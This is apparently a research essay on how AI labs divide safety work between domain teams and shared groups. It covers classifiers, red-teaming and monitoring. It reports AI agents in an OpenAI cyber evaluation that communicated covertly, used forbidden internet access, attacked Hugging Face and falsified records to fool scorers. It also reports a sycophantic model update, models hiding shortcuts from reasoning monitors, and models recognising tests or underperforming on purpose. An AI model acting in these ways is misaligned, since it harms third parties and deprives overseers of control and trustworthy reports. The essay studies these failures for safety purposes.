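Domain teams may put very different amounts of effort into elicitation. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and one million tokens (small pieces of text) for its main attempt at the RNA task, while AISI's median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Because the organizations and tasks differ, the gap doesn't show that either lab neglects biology. Anthropic set its time limit to match the human participants, who were supposed to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. But matching a person's time is a poor way to find a model's best performance. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from.

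A lab can fix this without merging its teams by requiring each team to report how scores change with a larger budget, and to keep increasing the budget until the gains become small. A shared evaluation group wouldn't guarantee equal effort either. Its engineers might be much better at getting a model to write exploits than at getting it to plan an experiment, because they know more about software.

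The thresholds that separate teams set can also be hard to compare. Google's November 2025 report is a good example:

| Domain | Basis for the assessment |
|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | Expected extra harm from helping actors with low or medium resources |
| **Cyberattack** | How far a model lowers the cost of high-impact attacks |
| **Research automation** | Researchers' overall view of when stronger protections are needed, with no numerical model of the harm |
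| **Misalignment** | Tests of stealth and situational awareness, with no explicit criteria for acceptable risk |

An executive can't tell from this whether a model just below the cyber threshold is more dangerous than one just below the threshold for research automation. Decisions about where to add staff or computing power could then depend on which domain lead argues better. OpenAI has a similar problem within one framework, where a model can reach Critical in biology by helping an expert, but in cyber only by doing nearly all of the work itself.

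Much of this difficulty comes from the dangers themselves rather than from having separate teams, since a single team would also struggle to compare a pandemic with a gradual loss of oversight. Google has tried to use expected harm more consistently and reported that this affected its results. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the early alert level for cyber, but not the one for CBRN, which an earlier model had reached under the old method. The common measure may be an improvement, but Google calls its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios highly uncertain. For now, a lab may do better to have domain leads explain to each other why they chose their thresholds than to put every danger on one numerical scale.

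Separate teams may also each build the same tools. Biological, cyber and autonomy tests all need isolated environments, logging and ways to stop a run. If each team had its own version, each would have to make changes like those AISI made after its incident, and the slowest team's tests would stay exposed the longest. Public documents rarely show how much duplication there is. Some is likely at Anthropic, where both Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team do cyber work.

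A lab can reduce duplicated work by having domain teams write their own tests on a shared platform, which is roughly what the Frontier Red Team's engineers provided in 2025. Some tools can't be shared, since a simulated company network is no use for designing RNA. Some duplication is also valuable, because a logging error in a single common platform could spoil the results in every domain.

Perhaps the most serious drawback is that a domain team may judge a model with tests it wrote itself. Its members may not want to admit that a test they spent months on has stopped being useful, or they may explain away a result that would delay a release. Anthropic's red-teaming had a small version of this problem, since the experts rated scenarios they had produced with the model. An expert who worked hard to get a good plan out of a model could rate the plan too highly or give the model too little credit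 for it.

Specialists sometimes criticize their tests even when it doesn't suit them. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on the DNA screening test, so Anthropic gives up a reassuring result by dropping it. Outsiders also did much of the work. SecureBio developed the DNA test, Dyno graded the RNA task against the rubric it used for human candidates, and independent experts graded the crop-disease exercise. In June, the final decision lay with the Responsible Scaling Officer, not the specialists. Independent review can reduce the conflict of interest if the reviewers know enough biology to notice when a specialist is wrong.

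## What is gained and lost when red-teaming and classifiers are shared?

Shared groups for red-teaming and classifiers can reduce the duplicated tools and the conflict of interest that come with separate domain teams. They save more work when more of a safeguard built for one danger can be reused for another. This is easiest to check for classifiers, because Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it makes them.

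### From a written policy to a blocked request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, which starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, a classifier tends to block too many harmless requests.

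A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Other software translates and rephrases these examples, and a model invents new attacks to add. Engineers mix in ordinary harmless conversations and train a language model to tell the two kinds apart. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

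A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but stops more legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues first limited how often the classifiers could wrongly block requests. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

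Their first prototype shows how large this trade-off can be. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a domain. They didn't find one, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version focused on chemical weapons questions raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for a model with safety training alone.

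Sharma and colleagues also used the improved method with rules for all CBRN weapons. That version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the figure for chemical weapons, although the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. A shared team can therefore reuse its method in a new domain, but it can't assume the rate of wrong refusals will stay the same.

### What carries over from biology to cyber

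The division below is a judgment based mainly on Anthropic's accounts of its biology and cyber classifiers.

| Step | What a shared group can reuse | What domain experts must redo |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy** | The format | Every category, and the lines between them |
| **Training examples** | Software that generates, translates and rephrases them | Checks that the examples are realistic and correctly labeled |
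| **Training** | Nearly everything | Very little |
| **Blocking threshold** | Tools for measuring the trade-off | How much missed harm to accept, and which legitimate users to test on |
| **Testing** | Attack tools, bounty programs | The target questions, and the judgment of whether an answer is dangerous |
| **Exemptions** | Identity checks, account systems | Who qualifies, and for what |

Anthropic redid most of these steps for biology in the summer of 2026, after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The update cut biology-related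 "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. Any classifier engineer could have done the retraining, but deciding which questions from doctors and students were safe to allow took knowledge of biology.

The rules for cyber are very different from those for biology. In July 2026 Anthropic published four categories of cyber use for Fable 5: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. In biology, the topic of a request largely determines how to handle it, and in August Fable 5 was still passing dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. The topic is less informative in cyber, because a criminal and a security tester hired by the target may both ask for an exploit. They differ in who they are and what they have permission to do. In the recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*,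 the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team called legitimate security work and harmful attacks extremely hard to tell apart.

Anthropic addresses this partly by vetting users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with less blocking. The company has a similar program for life scientists, so it can probably reuse the forms and account systems. But confirming that a life scientist works at a university laboratory is different from confirming that a security professional's client has agreed to an attack on its network.

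The cyber policy also needs regular attention from specialists. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests that used to be dangerous become routine, and specialists have to identify them.

A shared team that watches only the company-wide average could miss harm to a small group of users. In the 2025 study, wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. A chemist might find the product nearly useless while the overall refusal rate stayed below half a percent.

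### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer designs. In the final version, a *probe*, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, screens every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that examines the answer together with the request. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

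In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. All the questions were about CBRN weapons.

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older design, separate checks of request and answer** | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
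| **One classifier for request and answer together** | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| **Two classifiers in sequence** | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| **Final version, with a probe** | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the total extra computing for the final version at about 1%. The "40x" reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the 150% system in the table, not the 2025 system.

The other improvements are less certain. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain much of the difference. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their rebuilt version of the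 older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop doesn't seem to come from the new design.

A lab can run a separate classifier for each domain at about 1% extra computing, so saving computing is little reason to make one classifier cover everything. The stronger reason to share is that few people can do the work. A probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so someone with access to that model has to train a new probe for each release. Without sharing, three domain teams would each have to learn how to do this.

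Some designs are also harder to reuse than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguard checks whether a conversation is about biology. A cybersecurity version would need a completely different check, which might be less useful because so much ordinary programming is closely related to cybersecurity.

### Automated red-teaming

In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had outperformed the people who took part in bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The system at least matched the best human submission in all 24 cases and beat it in 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

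Speed is a good argument for sharing. A group that can test a classifier in two days could test several domains' safeguards before a launch and retest them after each fix. A lab that relies on bounties lasting months might get only one round of testing per model.

The 23 wins are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the same eight questions recur and the three classifiers probably have much in common. Anthropic also ran the bounties and the automated system, and it hasn't said whether the system had information about the classifiers that outsiders lacked.

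The comparison shows what a shared tool could do, but it covers only biological classifiers, so it doesn't show that the tool would transfer to another domain. An automated attacker needs target questions and a way to recognize a dangerous answer. In cyber, the harm may come from a long series of actions, each of which could be legitimate with the right permission.

Anthropic has also tried automated red-teaming on cyber safeguards. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. But Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unlike real cyber use. The company didn't compare the results with those of human testers, and it hasn't said that it used the same system as for biology.

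Even in biology, the tool doesn't remove the need for specialists. In the 2025 bounty, participants got past the safeguard on the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. The choice of questions can therefore make the same safeguard look strong or weak, and choosing the ones a real attacker would need answered takes domain knowledge.

Grading is also a weak point. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful red-teamers mainly exploited the automated grading rather than the safeguards, and that many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores indicated. An automated attacker trained against a similar grader could learn to exploit it much faster, and a domain expert would have to read some of the attacker's high-scoring answers to tell whether it had.

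### Microsoft's shared red team

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, drew eight lessons from the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out between 2021 and October 2024.

Several of the lessons are reasons for having a shared team. Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and a tester who has learned them on one product can try them on the next. Many weaknesses were in the surrounding system, such as an outdated component in a video service, rather than in the AI model. There were too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates attacks and scores the results. It would make little sense for each product team to write its own.

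Even with automation, the team still needed subject experts. AI graders could detect hate speech or explicit sexual material in an answer, but they were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN. Without an expert's help, a tester might report harmless textbook material as a dangerous leak, or overlook a dangerous answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe how the red team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on written guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines would set out the scenarios to test, examples of acceptable and risky responses, and the harm that each kind of failure could do. Guidelines like these let generalists handle clear cases and save the experts' time for difficult ones. They would probably work less well for biological weapons, where one wrong step can make a plausible plan useless.

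The red team only finds risks, and product teams develop the fixes. This keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but it also makes them depend on people with other priorities to act on what they find.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on the team's year of testing AI agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list from April 2025. They include tampered plug-ins, agents that accept each other's claims about identity and permissions, and misleading material early in a session that affects later steps. Testers got past human approval of an agent's actions more consistently than any other control. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will miss some of these failures, because they appear only when testers follow a whole task through the complete system.

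These findings are probably the best argument for a shared red team. An agent with a weak approval process could contribute to a cyberattack or take a harmful action nobody intended. A biology team testing a model's answers about pathogens would have little reason to examine that process. A group that tests many kinds of product is more likely to notice a recurring weakness.

Investigations of misuse can benefit in a similar way. Anthropic has one Threat Intelligence team, whose September report covers seven areas, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse (Anthropic, 2026). Tracing linked accounts takes much the same skills in each area, although the team presumably needs a biologist to judge how far a user suspected of biological misuse had got.

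### Queues

A shared group can become a bottleneck, and Microsoft's figures offer some evidence of how heavy the load can get. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, compared with about 80 in the nearly four years before October 2024. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Many of those wouldn't have needed a red team, but someone had to decide which did. Microsoft has also added outside capacity through an alliance with 18 universities.

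Risk domains that share a launch date may need the same people in the same weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three models in the July release as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so both domains needed safeguards at once.

Sharing engineers doesn't have to make any domain wait longer. Suppose three domain teams of four engineers would each take six weeks to build a classifier. A shared group of 12 that worked three times as fast, on one classifier at a time, would finish them after two, four and six weeks. The last domain would wait as long as before, and the other two would get their classifiers sooner. This advantage disappears if 12 people can't build a classifier three times as fast as four, as is often the case in software, or if the lab uses the merger as a reason to employ fewer engineers.

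Shared skills let a lab move staff to an urgent problem, but other domains may have to wait. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from various teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Biology launched with a very broad block and got a more precise classifier about two months later. Anthropic attributes the delay to the difficulty of tuning classifiers and doesn't mention a staff shortage. Still, a queue for shared staff could look like this in practice, with the model released on time and legitimate users in the last domain putting up with a cruder safeguard.

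Managers can also move a shared group from one job to another. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its long-range security research from mid-May to the end of September to use the resources for more immediate security improvements. The company argued that this would do more for safety, and it may have been right. When several domains depend on one group, someone has to choose which risks to address first, and a domain lead may have to wait months longer for promised work.

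### One flaw in every domain

If every domain uses the same safeguard, one flaw can weaken protection in all of them. Suppose a lab covers three domains, and each safeguard has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year.

Suppose three domains each have their own safeguard, and each safeguard independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the domains instead share one safeguard with the same 10% chance of a flaw that affects all three, the expected number of failures is still 0.3, but the chance that all three fail together rises to 10%.

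A more realistic lab would share some parts, such as the code that runs the classifiers, and keep others separate, such as the written policies. The middle column shows this case, with an assumed 5% chance of a flaw in the shared part and about 5.3% in each domain's own part, which keeps the total risk for each domain at 10%.

| | Three separate safeguards | Partly shared | One shared safeguard |
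|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected number of failures** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Chance of at least one failure** | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| **Chance that all three fail** | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Sharing makes a year with no failures more likely, but it also makes a simultaneous failure up to 100 times more likely. If three failures do three times the harm of one, the lab has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Simultaneous failure is worse if it overwhelms the people who respond. A lab with one broken safeguard can block that whole subject for a week, while a lab with three might have to withdraw the model. However, a shared flaw may need only one repair, instead of the three that separate flaws need.

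A shared group may also be better at the job. If its skill cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3%, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.3 to 0.09. The chance of all three safeguards failing at once would still be 30 times as high as if they were separate. Most labs should probably accept that tradeoff, unless they think a simultaneous failure would be far worse than three failures in different years.

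The calculation somewhat overstates the difference, because separate teams at one company wouldn't fail independently. They would protect the same model, borrow each other's code and probably train their classifiers from the same few language models.

Safeguards can also fail because of how classifiers are run. In the 2025 bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the software that ran the classifiers. Anthropic's biological classifiers also did not run on contractors' chats with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If all domains' classifiers run through the same software, either kind of mistake could affect all of them, even if separate teams wrote the policies and trained the classifiers.

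Using different designs can reduce the danger without separate teams. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, even though all had learned from much the same data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. A shared group could give every domain both kinds of protection with little extra computation, but it would still need to check that the software was running them.

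## Which dangers fall between teams, and have labs missed any that way?

However a lab divides its safety work, some dangers will belong to no team, or to several at once. Three incidents at OpenAI and Google look at least partly like this, although haste, commercial incentives and mistakes may explain much of what happened. Other industries have much fuller records, which researchers have used to work out how organizations full of competent specialists miss problems between their specialties.

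### How organizations miss what lies between their parts

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They gathered data on the industry's product development projects from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. The leading firm in one generation of machines nearly always lost its lead in the next. These firms knew the components well but misjudged changes in how the components had to work together.

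Kasper Instruments, one of the firms Henderson and Clark studied, had success with machines that held a patterned mask against the wafer. A newer type left a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer, so the mechanism that set the gap had to be far more accurate. Kasper's engineers examined a Canon machine of the newer type and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's teams and channels of communication come to match the parts of its product, and staff then stop asking how the parts interact. A lab that has tested single AI agents for years could make the same mistake about agents that share discoveries with each other. But the study covers one industry and the harm was commercial, so it is better evidence about what experts overlook than about how often a disaster follows.

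Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles (2004) measured the gaps between teams in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*. They asked the designers of a Pratt & Whitney jet engine which of its 54 components depended on each other, and found 569 such interfaces. They also asked the component teams which other teams they had discussed technical matters with. For 220 of the interfaces, or 39%, the two teams reported no direct discussion. These gaps were more common between teams that worked on different systems within the engine.

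Some of those teams may have had nothing to discuss, because a standard already covered the interface or a third team passed the information along. The company finished the engine, so a missing conversation suggests where to look for problems but doesn't prove there are any. A lab could easily copy the method by listing which safety jobs depend on each other, asking staff whom they talked to during the last model launch, and comparing the two lists.

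Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer (2000) offered a psychological explanation in *Coordination Neglect*, a research review. They argued that people who organize work focus on dividing it up and give too little thought to putting the pieces back together. When something goes wrong, they tend to improve one of the pieces. Specialists also overestimate how well outsiders understand them. In a 1990 experiment, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of familiar songs for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to recognize half, but the listeners named only three of 120. A security engineer who writes a two-line alert for an alignment researcher could be just as overconfident about being understood.

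In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) showed how dangers can be missed between levels of an organization as well as between teams. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Using NASA's archives and interviews, Vaughan found that engineers had seen damage to the joint's seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time. Part of the problem was what she calls "structural secrecy", which can occur without anyone hiding anything. Reports got shorter at each level of review, so the specialists' doubts tended to drop out, and the safety staff depended on the project for their information. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer objected to launching in the cold, but the most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about it.

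NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing during launch. Engineers assessing the strike tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this group had no clear place in the organization, and that the shuttle program controlled both the schedule and the technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would have to approve any exception to the technical requirements and would decide which events counted as anomalies.

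That last duty is probably the most relevant to AI labs. The people who judge whether an odd result is a warning can easily dismiss it if a warning would delay their own work. Still, both investigations worked backwards from an accident, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Shuttles had lost foam on many earlier flights and landed safely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

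The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a cyber capability evaluation. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a sandbox, with safeguards off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from two AI safety research organizations, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

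The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test scored them. The test was meant to measure what a model could do for a criminal, but the agents acted against their developer's intentions, which is a different risk domain.

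Staff noticed parts of this well before the attack. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not public; the leaders of the July response did not know the significance |
| **June 27** | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and identified the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
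| **July 5** | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service and closed the known routes; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| **July 19** | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

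OpenAI's account doesn't name the team that ran the evaluation or the one that made the observation in May, but the work clearly involved at least three kinds of expertise. Cyber evaluators wanted to know whether a model could exploit a flaw. Security staff had to protect the company's systems. Alignment researchers study what a model does when it is stuck on a task, which a cyber capability test wasn't designed to measure.

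These groups could see different problems in the same facts. On July 5, the responders found a compromised service and repaired it, which is a sensible response to a break-in. An alignment researcher might have worried more that models were cooperating to get around their restrictions, in which case repairing one service wouldn't be enough. The agents found a new way to communicate within days.

The earliest evidence also appeared where a cyber team was unlikely to look. In May, agents started leaving each other notes during training. In the first note, an agent asked for a data file it needed for its task but couldn't reach. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Someone who only tested the finished model wouldn't have seen this. The danger also passed from one test to another.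 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access.

Teams organized by risk domain might not have caught the problem. A cyber team with its own monitoring would have understood how dangerous the agents' skills were, but it might not have seen the evidence from May, which came from ordinary training tasks. A loss-of-control team might have recognized that evidence but would have had no reason to watch a cyber test. OpenAI later appointed separate leaders for cyber and AI self-improvement, but that doesn't clearly settle who would handle such a case.

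A shared monitoring group that covered every use of a model would have had a better chance of catching the agents before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

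An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The people who received the June 27 alert understood enough to identify both the evaluation and the message board, but they let the run continue. About a week later, the message board's existence wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. This looks more like the pattern Vaughan described, in which reports lose detail as they move up the hierarchy, than like a lack of communication between two teams.

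OpenAI concluded that such behavior doesn't always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its planned protocol would specify which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. All of these changes could work under either structure. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so OpenAI is the only public source on who knew what.

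### The sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was unusually open about what its tests had left out.

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch, but no test it used in deployment decisions measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. For the most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Experts talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it.

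Some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as models that mirror a user's mood and users who come to rely on a model emotionally, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. The gap was therefore between research and evaluation of the same danger, rather than between two risk domains.

The training had a gap of the kind Henderson and Clark described. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together the changes may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A team could have tested its own change thoroughly and still missed their combined effect.

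Teams for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control probably wouldn't have caught the excessive flattery, because it isn't obviously part of any of those domains. A team for emotional harm might have, but OpenAI would first have had to consider the danger important enough to create one. The company wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus. A shared evaluation group could have added the researchers' tests to every launch fairly easily, but someone would still have had to tell the group that the tests existed and mattered.

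A few expert testers did warn that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they hadn't identified sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI considered their doubts but launched anyway because the users who tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that behavior problems could block a launch even when user metrics looked good. The missing test was partly a coordination problem, but the decision to launch was a judgment about how much weight to give the testers' doubts against positive user feedback.

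### A penalty on written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. It also warned that if training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it.

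Google disclosed a case of this in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's approach to the model's safety. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

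| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| **Features of solutions associated with shortcuts** | Up 26% |
| **Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning** | Down 61% |
| **Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them** | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in the run, about 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 later on, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking fast. The calculation is approximate because Google measured features associated with shortcuts rather than counting every shortcut. In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

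These figures don't show which team set up the penalty, who found the mistake or how long that took, so it's unclear whether the problem arose between teams or one person configured a training run badly. A division of labor could contribute, though. The people who design rewards want to stop models from taking shortcuts, and they might think penalizing every sign of one is a good way to do it. The people who monitor the models need the reasoning to stay honest, but they may never see the reward code.

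In a domain-owned structure, loss-of-control specialists would have understood the danger but probably wouldn't have reviewed the rewards for every training run. A shared group that maintains the training software could add an automatic check that blocks any run in which the model's reasoning is an input to a penalty. The group would need to know why this matters, but the check would then protect every team that used the software. This is one of the few cases where a shared technique group is clearly better at preventing a mistake, not just at noticing it.

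Like Google, Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these incidents have made it harder to judge whether current models are aligned ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A model might game its tests or misbehave on purpose without any sign of it in that reasoning. Later models could partly inherit the habit if Anthropic started their training on the earlier models' reasoning.

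Redwood Research blames Anthropic's processes for the incidents but adds that preserving readable reasoning wasn't a top priority at the company, because its risk report didn't depend on it much. Moving people between teams wouldn't have changed that priority. Redwood doesn't consider the incidents representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work.

### Models that recognize a test

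A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which can distort results in every risk domain. In a biology test, it might deliberately do badly and seem to be below a threshold. In a cyber test, it might look for the answers and seem more skilled than it is. In a test for loss of control, it might behave well because it expects someone to be checking. The three domain teams could each see a different symptom without realizing that the symptoms have the same cause.

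In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on chats. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones can probably do better.

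Later in 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated alignment tests. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is more worrying than the 13% figure because it suggests that recognizing tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

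The attack on Hugging Face offers more recent evidence of what models may do with such knowledge. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Under a looser definition, about 50% did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, although all the examples METR saw were small trials. The agents that explained their reasons wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

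They also wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, but OpenAI hadn't included that check. So a model can recognize a test, misunderstand it and act on the misunderstanding. These rates don't apply to models in general, because METR only looked at agents that had joined the message board, and many of them had been stuck on impossible tasks for a long time.

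It isn't obvious which team should deal with evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on them in its chapter on CBRN weapons. The chapters on cyberattack and harmful manipulation have no section with that title. Google may well have checked those domains too and reported the results elsewhere, such as in the separate alignment assessment. But a lab that organizes its report by danger has to choose where to put a problem that several dangers share, and readers of the other chapters may not see it.

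Recognition is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to count how often a model writes that it is being tested, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. If training has taught it to leave things out of its written reasoning, as in Google's small run, the count could fall while recognition rises. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because no benchmark for it existed yet.

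A shared group is better placed than the domain teams to measure how easily models recognize tests. It could apply one method to every domain's tests and tell a cyber team, for example, that its test is much easier to recognize than the biology team's. But it couldn't fix the tests alone, because making them realistic takes specialists in each domain. If a lab leaves the problem entirely to its alignment team, that team may measure recognition very well while the biology and cyber teams keep using tests that models easily recognize.

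### Could speed, incentives or plain error explain the failures better?

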